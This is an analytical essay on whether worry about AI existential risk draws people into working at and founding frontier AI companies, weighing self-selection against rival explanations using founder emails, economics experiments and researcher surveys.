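# Does concern about AI risk lead people to build frontier AI?

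## The pattern and what could produce it

Frontier AI companies, also called labs, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Several of their founders and many of their researchers also say that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. So some of the people most afraid of the technology are building it, but it is harder than it looks to establish whether fear helped lead them to do so.

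The pattern drew wide public attention in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company (alignment means getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%, as VandeHei and Allen reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, but he stayed in his job. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, also gave at least a 10% chance of extinction in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, and called that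 figure "ridiculously high".

Insiders call such an estimate a p(doom), for "probability of doom". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists several more. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, has put it as high as 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sees a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Amodei's phrase could cover outcomes well short of extinction, so the numbers do not all describe the same event. Here, "worried" means giving a substantial probability to an existential catastrophe caused by AI. There is no agreed threshold for "substantial", so a group can look very worried or hardly worried depending on the cutoff a survey uses.

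It also matters what worried people do once they have the job. Capabilities work makes AI models more able, while safety work is research and policy work meant to make AI less dangerous. Hubinger does safety work, so he can at least say that his job is part of the remedy. Coxon did capabilities work. In his resignation thread, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a new model learns from vast amounts of data. In *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson describes a similar mismatch between people's concerns and their work on a larger scale. More than a thousand people, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed an open letter in July 2026 about the pace of AI development, and Thompson wrote that most of them then went back to work on more powerful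 AI.

### Self-selection and its four rivals

Self-selection occurs when a group differs from the population it came from because people choose whether to join. Choir members sing better than their neighbours, for example, and much of the gap existed before they joined, because people who cannot sing seldom apply. In the case of AI, the claim is that worry about the risks makes a person more likely to join a frontier company than an otherwise similar person who is not worried.

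If that is right, joiners were already worried before they joined, and evidence from before the job counts for much more than anything they say afterwards. There is a little such evidence. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) points to a 62-page discussion from October 2013 in which Amodei debated the risk from superintelligence with other people concerned about it. Amodei did not work in technology at the time, so no AI company can have given him the idea. This shows that one man was worried before he joined, but estimating how often worried people go on to build frontier AI would also require counting those who were equally worried in 2013 and did something else.

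Four other processes could fill a company with worried people, or make it look full of them, even if worry never drew anyone in.

The first possible explanation is a common cause, a third factor that produces both the worry and the wish to build. The obvious candidate is expecting AGI soon, and surveys of researchers find that people who expect this tend to worry more. People who expect AGI within a few years find AI both more frightening and more exciting to work on than other people do. Values could also be a common cause. Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a 2022 piece by Alexander, imagines a world in which oil companies and environmental activists belong to one community and go to the same parties, and says that AI capabilities and AI safety people already live like this. AI Impacts' reply, also titled *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, suggests this is because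 both camps think humanity's long-term goal should be a technological utopia. Social circles might matter too, since people in this community hear about jobs as well as the arguments for worry. In all these cases people still choose whether to work on frontier AI, but for reasons other than worry. Comparing worried and unworried people who have the same expectations, values and friends would test this explanation. If the worried people in that comparison are no more likely to work on frontier AI, then worry isn't what leads people to do so.

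In conversion, the order is reversed, and people become worried only after they join. Frontier companies are a plausible place for this to happen. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on 25 in-depth interviews with experts. Researchers at frontier companies regularly discussed AI that improves itself, with encouragement from their superiors, while academics were systematically sceptical. The paper suggests that closeness to the newest models and a difference in culture may explain the gap. Researchers can take self-improvement seriously without worrying about it, though it is the scenario that Coxon and Hubinger both named. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. This fits conversion, since learning the arguments may change minds, but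 it fits equally well if people who are already worried go and learn the arguments. A single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, so one would have to ask the same employees on their first day and again some years later.

Attrition changes a company's make-up whenever some kinds of people leave more often than others. If unworried staff get bored or are hired away at a higher rate, the worried share rises even if nobody joined because of worry. The share can also fall when worried people leave. After Coxon, who was worried, resigned from Anthropic, a survey of its staff would have undercounted the worried people it had attracted. People who leave one AI company may also go on to work at another. Anthropic grew out of a group who left OpenAI over safety, as Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman noted in *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Exit records would show how much attrition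 had changed the worried share if someone could link them to what each person thought when hired.

The last possibility is selective speech, in which the worried are the ones outsiders hear. An engineer who posts that he expects things to be fine does not get 100 million views. Gold and colleagues report that nearly 1,400 employees of AI companies signed the July letter, but that count does not measure the views of those who did not sign. A more cynical version holds that the speakers do not mean what they say. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, treats extinction warnings as advertising for the technology's power. Alexander replies that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to advertise, and the 2013 discussion is good evidence for that in Amodei's case. Coxon thinks the distortion goes the other way, and wrote that many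 executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press but admit to fear in private. An anonymous questionnaire answered by nearly all staff would show whether public statements overstate or understate their concern, and by how much.

Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in the exchange that VandeHei and Allen reported that, in general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are. Perhaps the senior people joined early, when few people who weren't worried would have bothered. Perhaps years of watching models improve changed their minds, or their calmer contemporaries left. Senior people may also feel freer to talk. Marks may well be right about his colleagues, but his remark fits almost any of these explanations, so it does little to show which is correct.

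### The selection ratio

The selection ratio is the share of worried people who join a frontier company divided by the share of comparable unworried people who join. The ratio is 1 if both groups join at the same rate, above 1 if worried people are more likely to join, and below 1 if they are less likely to.

In an invented example, 300 of the 10,000 researchers who could plausibly work at a frontier company are worried about AI risk. Sixty of those 300 join (20%), as do 485 of the other 9,700 (5%). Worried researchers are therefore four times as likely to join, a selection ratio of 4, which is strong selection by any ordinary standard. Yet only 60 of the company's 545 researchers, or 11%, are worried. A visitor who noticed that most of them were not worried might reasonably but wrongly conclude that worry had nothing to do with who joined.

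The share of a company's staff who are worried doesn't show whether worried people are more likely to join unless one also knows the share in the pool it recruits from. The selection ratio equals the odds that a joiner is worried (60 to 485) divided by the odds that someone in the pool is worried (300 to 9,700). Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. If those researchers are the right pool and 10% counts as worried, a company in which half the staff are worried has a selection ratio of about 1, and a ratio of 4 would require roughly 80% of its recruits to be worried. The result therefore depends heavily on who counts as "comparable". Many conference authors would never apply to a frontier company, and the pool that matters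 is the people who could get an offer and might take it.

A second invented case shows how a common cause can link worry to joining even when worry has no effect on anyone's decision. Of 10,000 researchers, 1,000 expect AGI soon, and 20% of them join whether they are worried or not. The other 9,000 do not expect it soon, and 4% of them join. Worry is more common among those who expect AGI soon.

| | Worried | Of whom join | Not worried | Of whom join |
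|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expect AGI soon | 250 | 50 (20%) | 750 | 150 (20%) |
| Do not | 50 | 2 (4%) | 8,950 | 358 (4%) |
| Everyone | 300 | 52 (17.3%) | 9,700 | 508 (5.2%) |

The ratio is exactly 1 within each group but about 3.3 for everyone together, which is close to the 4 in the first case. An investigator who never asked about AGI would therefore report strong selection on worry when there is none.

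If a campaign persuaded another 100 researchers to worry, without changing when they expected AGI, the result would differ between the two cases. In the first case, if the ratio of 4 really reflects the effect of worry, about 15 more of them would join a frontier company, because 20% would join instead of 5%. In the second case, the campaign would not lead any more of them to join. People who publicise the risk in the hope of slowing AI down therefore have some reason to care which case is true.

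The natural remedy is to compare people with the same expectations about AGI, but this can remove part of the effect being measured. Some people read that AI might kill everyone, study the field because that worries them, and only then conclude that AGI is near. Their worry led to the expectation, so an analysis that holds the expectation fixed will miss part of what worry did. Avoiding this error requires knowing whether the worry or the expectation came first, which again requires evidence from before people took the job.

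### Why economists would expect the reverse

Labour economics gives good reason to expect a selection ratio below 1. People who find a job objectionable tend to avoid it or want more pay for it. Adam Smith thought this explained the high pay of actors and opera singers in 1776, when the public considered performing for money disreputable.

Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, put the idea into a small model and tested it. In the model a worker accepts a job if

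w − c − θ × I ≥ u

where w is the wage, c the cost of the effort, I how immoral the job seems, θ (theta) how much this worker minds doing immoral work, and u what the worker could have elsewhere. Raise I, and fewer people accept at any given wage, so employers have to pay more. The people who still accept are those with a low θ.

Swiss wages fit this pattern, with higher pay in industries seen as more immoral. The three economists had 177 students rate industries from very moral to very immoral and matched the ratings with a national labour survey. After adjusting for workers' age and experience, the size of the industry and other differences, they found that wages were about 15% higher for each standard deviation of perceived immorality. In a second set of industries, picked by research assistants who did not know the hypothesis, the premium was 7% or 9%, depending on who did the rating.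 Because weapons makers and tobacco wholesalers may differ from other employers in ways that surveys don't record, the economists also created labour markets in the laboratory, where only the morality of the job varied.

In the first experiment, 240 participants began with a game in which they could lie to earn money at the expense of another player and a children's charity. The 66 who lied for gain counted as less concerned with morality. Everyone then bid for work over 15 rounds. In some markets the work was giving a client honest and mostly harmless advice, and in others it was giving dishonest advice that would probably cost the client money and cut a donation for malaria treatment. Nearly everyone bid for the honest work. Participants who had lied for gain bid for the dishonest work 91% of the time, compared with 62% for the rest, and wages for it stayed well above those for honest work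 to the end.

In that experiment, refusing the job could mean less harm, so the scrupulous participants may have been doing good in the only way they could. The second experiment, with 354 participants, ruled this out, and its conditions were much closer to the AI case. Each market had four jobs, and computer-controlled workers took any that the humans left, so refusing prevented nothing. The work was to send Americans a false statement about gun deaths and to move money from a gun-safety charity to the National Rifle Association. A worker who took the job could cut the sum moved from 0.60 to 0.40 francs, at a personal cost of 0.20 francs. Someone who cared only about results should have wanted this job as much as a matching job that did good, since taking either one offered the same chance to improve the outcome. The scrupulous participants still bid less often than the others (79% against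 97%) and asked for more when they did (1.98 francs against 1.13). In both experiments they ended up in the immoral jobs at about two-thirds the rate of the others, so a selection ratio for scruples would be about 0.67. Schneider and colleagues conclude that people dislike taking part in such work whatever the consequences.

The researchers were surprised that workers in the harmful jobs paid to reduce the harm about 34% of the time, while workers in the beneficial jobs paid to increase the benefit only about 17%. The higher wages for harmful work may explain part of the difference, and some workers may have wanted to make amends.

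### What would have to be different for worry to attract

The economists measured how much a person minds doing wrong (θ), whereas worried researchers differ from their colleagues in how dangerous they think the job is, which is closer to I. But the model multiplies the two, so among equally scrupulous people, the worried ones should stay away. On this account, the worried people who do join would tend to be those who least mind taking part, or those the company pays enough to overcome their reluctance.

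Two popular explanations can account for worry failing to keep people out, which brings the ratio up towards 1, but neither gives a worried person more reason to join than an unworried one. The first is money and status. *Making Sense of the Death Race* describes an engineer who thinks everyone will probably die, reckons that one person's choice hardly changes the odds, and meanwhile enjoys enormous pay and the respect of important people. Such engineers may well exist, but the pay also attracts unworried engineers, who have less to overcome. The second explanation is that somebody else would build the AI anyway. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that Musk has indicated this as his reason for taking part. The second Swiss experiment made the equivalent true by design, and scrupulous people still stayed away more than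 the others did.

For concern about AI risk to draw people into building frontier AI, the job has to offer something that matters more to them the more worried they are, and the natural candidate is the chance to prevent the harm. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge this possibility: someone who wants to limit the damage from tobacco or firearms might do a lot of good by designing safer products inside the industry, and if most workers thought this way, public-spirited people would flock to harmful industries and accept lower pay. Their participants did not behave like that, but the most a participant could do was to shift 0.20 francs less. A researcher who thinks AI has a one in ten chance of killing everyone may believe that a few good decisions at the right company would change those odds. The larger the catastrophe people expect, the more reason such a belief gives them to take the job,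 and it gives no reason to those who expect no catastrophe.

Only 12% of the Swiss participants thought the work they were bidding for, moving money from the gun-safety charity to the National Rifle Association, was ethical. A worried AI researcher, by contrast, may see one frontier company as reckless and another as the best hope of a good outcome. Thompson reports that Coxon left OpenAI for Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, so worry influenced his choice of employer, though it may not have drawn him into the industry. He later came to see that reputation as part of the problem. According to Chivers's *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026), Coxon accused Anthropic of believing it was the only responsible lab and racing to get there first for that reason.

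Reputation among friends also matters. The experimenters displayed each worker's photograph next to the jobs that worker had taken, so accepting a job risked at least mild embarrassment. If Alexander's description of the shared parties is accurate, a worried researcher who joins a frontier company may face little embarrassment and may even gain standing.

Comparing pay is one way to test why worried people join, without relying on their stated motives. If they join to prevent a catastrophe, they should accept less money than equally skilled colleagues who aren't worried, but if they join despite the worry, they should demand more.

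## Founders who feared AI and started AI companies

Founders have far more control over a company than employees do, so someone who hopes to prevent an AI catastrophe from inside the industry has the most to gain by starting a company. Several people seem to have reasoned this way. The newsletter Ben's Bites summarizes a New York Times history of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic by saying that the people most afraid of AI decided they should build it.

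Some of these founders were certainly afraid of AI, but it is harder to tell how much their fear influenced their decision to start a company. The best evidence is again what they wrote beforehand, because founders later have to persuade recruits, investors and regulators.

### DeepMind

Shane Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg had wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) long before that. He had worked at Webmind, a startup run by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, and in the early 2000s the two men popularised the term AGI, when most researchers thought the idea was cranky.

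*Machine super intelligence*, Legg's doctoral thesis (2008), set out a mathematical ideal of an agent that can learn to do well in any computable environment. At the end, he wrote that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power, and that careful preparation might avert disaster and bring about great prosperity. He was thus considering both the danger and the appeal of such machines two years before he co-founded DeepMind. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, gave him a $10,000 prize.

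The institute also ran a conference, the Singularity Summit, with money from the investor Peter Thiel. Legg and Hassabis spoke there in 2010 and used the event to meet Thiel, whose fund became an early backer of DeepMind. People who worried about AI therefore helped the company find funding. But the summit also drew people who simply wanted AGI to arrive, so a shared social circle could explain the connection as well as fear could.

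Legg's clearest statement about risk came in a June 2011 interview. He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen close behind. He put the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and doubted that anyone had a good estimate. When the interviewer asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI safe before building it, Legg described a chicken-and-egg problem, because abstract analysis of AGI's dangers would be very shaky without a concrete understanding of AGI. That argument gives a worried person a reason to build AI, but Legg had already co-founded DeepMind when he made it, so he may have been justifying that decision.

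Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for $400 million. According to the blog post *What is superintelligence?* (2016), DeepMind made it a condition that Google set up an AI ethics board. Founders who wanted only the money had little reason to ask for one. Google never disclosed the board's members, so outsiders cannot judge what the condition achieved. Scientific ambition is at least as prominent in DeepMind's history as concern about AI risk. In 2023, VentureBeat quoted DeepMind's mission of answering the world's biggest questions by "understanding and recreating intelligence itself".

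### OpenAI

OpenAI's founding is the best documented, because Elon Musk sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2024, and the case made many of the founders' emails public. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The collection may be lopsided, since the parties to a lawsuit choose exhibits that help them, but nobody wrote these emails with hindsight.

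On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit holding the technology for the world and startup-like pay for the staff. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the exchange.

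Altman had already written in a blog post that February that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and Musk had been warning about AI in public since 2014. Both men therefore feared AI before OpenAI existed. They went from wanting to stop AI to building it because they also believed that AI was inevitable and that Google was the wrong company to get there first. Someone equally afraid who held neither belief would have had no reason to start a lab.

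A month later Altman proposed that safety should be "a first-class requirement". In Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*, he also suggested holding back a public letter on regulation until the lab was going, then releasing it as something the work had made him think about. Musk agreed. The delay doesn't make the concern insincere, but Altman's plan to present an existing concern as one that came from the lab's work is a good reason to be careful with founders' public warnings.

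Throughout the emails, OpenAI's founders express distrust of whoever was ahead. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if it won. He later traced OpenAI's origin to arguments with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who he thought did not take AI safety seriously enough. By September 2017 two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, had begun to distrust Musk. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", that Musk feared Hassabis might create one, and that the control Musk was demanding would let him become a dictator too. In the same email, which Internal Tech Emails also reproduces, they asked Altman whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals. They admitted that the prospect of a financial return within a few years had been driving their decisions.

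OpenAI's founders voiced fears of both an AGI dictatorship and an AI that escapes everyone's control, but the fear of dictatorship explains much better why they decided to build AI. Someone who expects AI to escape whoever builds it has a reason to want nobody to build it yet, while someone who expects it to obey its owner, and distrusts the likely owner, has a reason to build it first. The fear of dictatorship also explains how the job could become more attractive as the danger grows, which the economists' model of immoral work did not.

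In that email, Sutskever and Brockman also likened their own carelessness about control to the attitude of AI experts who dismiss safety "because they don't really believe that they'll build AGI". Here two founders who fit the pattern are giving the common-cause explanation, that people who expect to build AGI also take its danger seriously.

According to the emails, OpenAI first offered its founding team salaries of $175,000 each, although one of them, Wojciech Zaremba, had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook. A draft of the launch announcement warned that the pay was low compared with what others would offer. Accepting lower pay is consistent with a sense of mission, but the mission included open research and the chance to do great science as well as safety. OpenAI also raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000 the day after the launch, after hearing that DeepMind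 was preparing counteroffers.

Musk's motives were mixed from the start. He gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years (Legum, 2026, *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*), but in a November 2015 email that OpenAI later published, he wrote that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. He then tried to make OpenAI part of Tesla, his car company, calling this the only path that could "even hope to hold a candle to Google" (Fortune, 2024).

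According to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026), Musk said in July 2026 that he had backed OpenAI to offset Google's near-total control of AI. He also said that OpenAI, and Anthropic's later split from it, had accelerated a race he hoped to slow. The emails support what he said about Google. They give much less support to his claim about slowing the race, since in early 2016 he was telling colleagues to instil "a high sense of urgency" and show results within six to nine months.

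### Anthropic

Seven OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), former employees say the group left mainly because it thought OpenAI's leaders were not taking safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some added that Dario Amodei and Altman did not get on. VentureBeat mentions objections to OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft. These accounts all came later, but there is good evidence that the worry about safety predated the company. Besides the 2013 discussion of superintelligence, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a paper on how AI systems could cause accidents.

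Anthropic is a poor example of fear drawing people into the AI industry, because its founders already worked in it. Dario Amodei, for instance, was OpenAI's vice president of research. Finding out what drew the founders in would require looking at why they joined OpenAI or Google years earlier. In 2020 and 2021, worry seems to have led them to leave one frontier company and start another. They could have gone to a university or a nonprofit instead, so their decision to build frontier models again still needs an explanation.

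Anthropic explained why a safety organisation would build frontier AI in *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023. It argued that AI might soon transform the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, and that nobody knows how to train very powerful systems to behave safely. Some dangers may appear only in the most capable models, and some safety methods, such as using AI to help supervise AI, work only when the models are good enough. Anthropic concluded that a safety organisation needs frontier models, which are expensive, and accepted that this might add to the race. Legg had made a rougher version of the same argument in 2011.

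People who think the important safety research requires frontier models have more reason to build them the more worried they are, but those who think researchers can learn enough from weaker models will see the same argument as permission for the founders to do what they already wanted to do. The document came two years after the founding, so it can show that the founders had a coherent reason, but not that this reason motivated them in 2021.

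Anthropic's stock-market filing, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (October 2026), contains more evidence about who controls the company than about whether its founders feared AI. It gives the company's purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". A trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, generally elects a majority of the board. A separate company belonging to the founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. People who left OpenAI because they distrusted its leaders might well want this arrangement, but people who liked being in charge would want it too.

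In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the company's prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. Nolan notes that the prospectus did warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies going public have legal reasons to list risks and commercial reasons not to dwell on them, so neither the warning nor its brevity is much evidence of what the founders believed five years earlier. Anthropic's market value of about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading doesn't show what motivated them in 2021 either.

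### xAI and Safe Superintelligence

Musk incorporated xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. When he launched the company publicly that July, he said its aim was to understand the universe and argued that the safest AI would be one that was "maximally curious and truth-seeking". VentureBeat reported at the time that he had left OpenAI because it wasn't doing enough to develop AGI safely. But Legum notes that Musk cited a conflict with his role at Tesla when he left in February 2018, and the 2017 emails are mostly about who would control OpenAI. Musk's fear of AI predated xAI by nine years, but rivalry with OpenAI alone would explain why he founded the company just as well.

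Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, a month after he left OpenAI. His concern with safety was documented by July 2023, when OpenAI announced that he would make aligning superintelligence his core focus, with 20% of its computing power behind the effort. That November he voted with other board members to remove Altman, and then regretted it. The new company promised to build only a safe superintelligence, to shield the work from commercial pressure, and to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. Sutskever had already spent most of the previous decade trying to build AGI, so for him too, worry about AI explains his choice of company better than his decision to work on AGI.

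### Frontier developers with no such origin

Many frontier developers did not start out of concern about AI risk. Google set up its Google Brain team in 2011, and Andrew Ng, who helped found it, later compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Facebook, now Meta, opened its AI lab in 2013 under Yann LeCun, who has long dismissed talk of extinction. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, said in 2016 that the idea of AI as a huge danger "seems farfetched to me". Researchers from DeepMind and Meta started Mistral in Paris in 2023. In China, Liang Wenfeng built DeepSeek out of his hedge fund, and he spoke of curiosity and said Chinese companies needed to innovate instead of copying. Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu also had commercial, scientific or national reasons.

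Of these seven companies and the five above, five had founders with a recorded fear of AI, which is odds of 5 to 7. If 5% of the people who could have started such a company were worried, or odds of 1 to 19, the selection ratio for founders would be nearly 14. If the right comparison is instead with people who already expected AGI and wanted to build it, and half of them were worried, the ratio drops to about 0.7. Fear looks like a powerful draw or a mild deterrent depending on the comparison group, and both percentages are invented because no one has counted either group.

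The count of twelve also overstates the evidence. OpenAI's founders were reacting to DeepMind, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence came out of OpenAI, and one of OpenAI's founders started xAI, so the five foundings by worried people are closer to one case than to five separate ones. A list of companies also leaves out worried people who started something else. Connor Leahy, for example, co-founded EleutherAI, a group that built openly available language models, then ran an AI safety company, and now campaigns against the development of superintelligence.

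### The unilateralist's curse

Even if every founder sincerely wanted to make AI safer, there is reason to expect too many of them. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explained why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When several people can each take a step alone, and each relies on their own judgement of whether it would do good, whoever most overrates the step is most likely to take it. The group therefore takes harmful steps more often than a typical member would, even if nobody in it is selfish or unusually foolish.

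Suppose that the true value to the world of founding another frontier company is −1, where 0 is neutral. Ten people each estimate this value with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1, and each founds a company if their estimate is above 0. A given person does so only if their error is greater than +1, which has a probability of 0.16. The probability that all ten hold back is 0.84¹⁰, or 0.18, so the probability that at least one founds a company is 0.82.

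On average, those who go ahead believe that the company is worth about +0.5. An investigator who interviewed them would find sincere, thoughtful people with good reasons, but would miss those who correctly judged that it was a bad idea, because they founded no company. If the ten had voted and acted only with a majority in favour, the chance that a company was founded would have been about 1 in 500. They could also have corrected for the curse individually. If each had required an estimate above about 1.1 instead of 0, the chance that anyone acted would have fallen back to 0.16.

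The example assumes that founding is harmful, which is what's in dispute. If founding were actually worth +1, it would be good that any one of ten people could go ahead. The curse gives a would-be founder reason to distrust their own optimism, but it can't show that any actual founding was a mistake.

The assumption of independent errors also fits poorly, because these people knew each other, read the same books and went to the same conferences. If all ten made exactly the same error, the chance that any of them would start a company would be 0.16, the same as for one person. However, talking to each other helps only if the doubters are heard in time. In January 2016 a correspondent warned Musk that OpenAI's plan to share its research openly might increase the danger, and pointed him to a critical blog post. Musk passed it on and Sutskever wrote a considered reply, but OpenAI's founding had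 been announced three weeks earlier.

The founders of these companies needed other people's money. DeepMind needed investors such as Thiel, and OpenAI needed Musk and other donors. Having to convince funders is a weaker check on founders than it seems, because a founder can approach many investors and needs only a few to agree. Whether a company gets funded therefore depends on the most optimistic investors.

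The founders reply that rivals were already building AI. Altman relied on this argument in his first email. Whether it excuses anyone morally is a separate question. In the model, the presence of rivals changes the true worth of founding a company, since one more lab may do less harm when several exist. If that worth rises from −1 to −0.2, each of the ten acts with probability 0.42, and the chance that at least one does is above 99%. Each founding does less damage, but a harmful one becomes almost certain, because a small harm is easier to mistake for a benefit. The reply succeeds only if the presence of rivals makes a new company worth more than zero.

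That is possible, and it is roughly what Anthropic's founders believed about leaving OpenAI. But those rivals existed partly because of earlier decisions of the same kind. Altman and Musk started OpenAI because of Google and DeepMind, and by 2021 people worried about AI wanted to get ahead of OpenAI. If one of the early companies was founded out of misplaced optimism, that mistake gave the next founders a stronger reason to start their own.

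## What surveys and open letters show about employees

A dozen companies, several of them offshoots of one another, are too few to settle whether concern about AI risk leads people to build AI. These companies have many thousands of employees, which would be a large enough sample if someone asked them the right questions at the right time. So far the evidence comes from surveys of AI researchers in general, most of whom work at universities, and from open letters that some frontier employees chose to sign.

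### AI researchers as a whole

Surveys of the whole field give a rough idea of the pool that frontier companies recruit from. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report on what they think is the largest such survey. They collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI-related papers to an online repository between January 2020 and February 2024, emailed 99,516 of them in June 2024, and received 4,260 usable responses. Of the respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations and 23% in industry or government. The response rate was under 8%, and the team accepts that respondents are unlikely to be perfectly typical.

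Researchers also answered an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and their 3,718 answers were sorted into 51 categories. Existential risk accounted for 3.4% of answers, or about 126 people. Alignment and control accounted for 4.0%, advanced AI for 2.0%, and human disempowerment for 1.0%. Together these four categories made up about 10% of answers, roughly the same share as malicious use alone (10.6%). Misuse, misinformation and job loss each accounted for between 7% and 10%. Of the researchers surveyed, 87% said that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks.

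O'Donovan and colleagues report no gap between researchers at firms and academics in how often they name existential risk. If worry drew people into industry, researchers at firms should name it more often. People at firms worried more than academics about hype (7% against 4%) and jobs (9% against 7%) and less about the environment. They were also more likely to think that the public worries too much about AI's risks, whereas one would expect the opposite if industry attracted worried people.

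This is only weak evidence against self-selection. The team doesn't report the existential-risk figures by sector. Fewer than 900 of the answers can have come from outside universities and research organisations, so a gap of 3.1% to 4.5% could easily have gone undetected. "Industry" here means any firm whose staff write AI papers, so very few of the answers may have come from frontier companies.

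Respondents' views differed much more by what they believed about AGI than by where they worked. Overall, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. Those who agreed were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5%, compared with 1% of those who did not), and much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

Belief in AGI could produce this pattern, since it gives people more reason both to fear AGI and to hurry towards it. Thinking AGI is inevitable also makes it easier to take part in building it, as it did for Altman when he wrote to Musk in 2015. But since 95% of believers named a worry other than extinction, those who wanted speed and those who feared extinction could be almost entirely different people. The 5% who named extinction may have wanted AI to go slower.

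If a company hired only people who think AGI is inevitable, whether or not they were worried, this common cause would produce a selection ratio of roughly 1.4 to 1.7 on these figures. The lower ratio leaves out respondents who neither agreed nor disagreed, and the higher one counts them as doubters. Both are well below the 3.3 in the earlier invented example of a common cause. But "inevitable" is a blunt measure, because it includes people who expect AGI in 2100. People who expect it within five years might be much more worried, and might have a much stronger wish to work where it is being developed.

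Fear and enthusiasm also often go together among AI scientists. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey by Bao and colleagues of 2,352 AI scientists, in which 40.9% saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21.2% of the public. Only 20.6% of the scientists were simply positive. It is therefore not very surprising that some people at OpenAI hold both views.

### Why one survey finds 3% and another finds half

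AI Impacts, a research group with an interest in existential risk, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and got results that look very different. It asked for probabilities, including the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to such an outcome. The 2024 survey that Alexander cites also asked for a probability, and over half of its respondents gave at least a 10% chance.

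Both results can be right. A researcher may put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry most about misinformation, because misinformation is already here. The open question records only each person's main worry, so it misses people who rank extinction second. Asking for a probability can overstate concern, because people who may have given extinction little thought have to write down some number. Zero looks overconfident, so an unsure person may well put 5% or 10%.

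O'Donovan and colleagues criticize the AI Impacts question for a related reason. They argue that it treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. That seems a fair complaint about using the numbers as forecasts, but it matters less here because even a poorly founded belief can affect which job someone takes.

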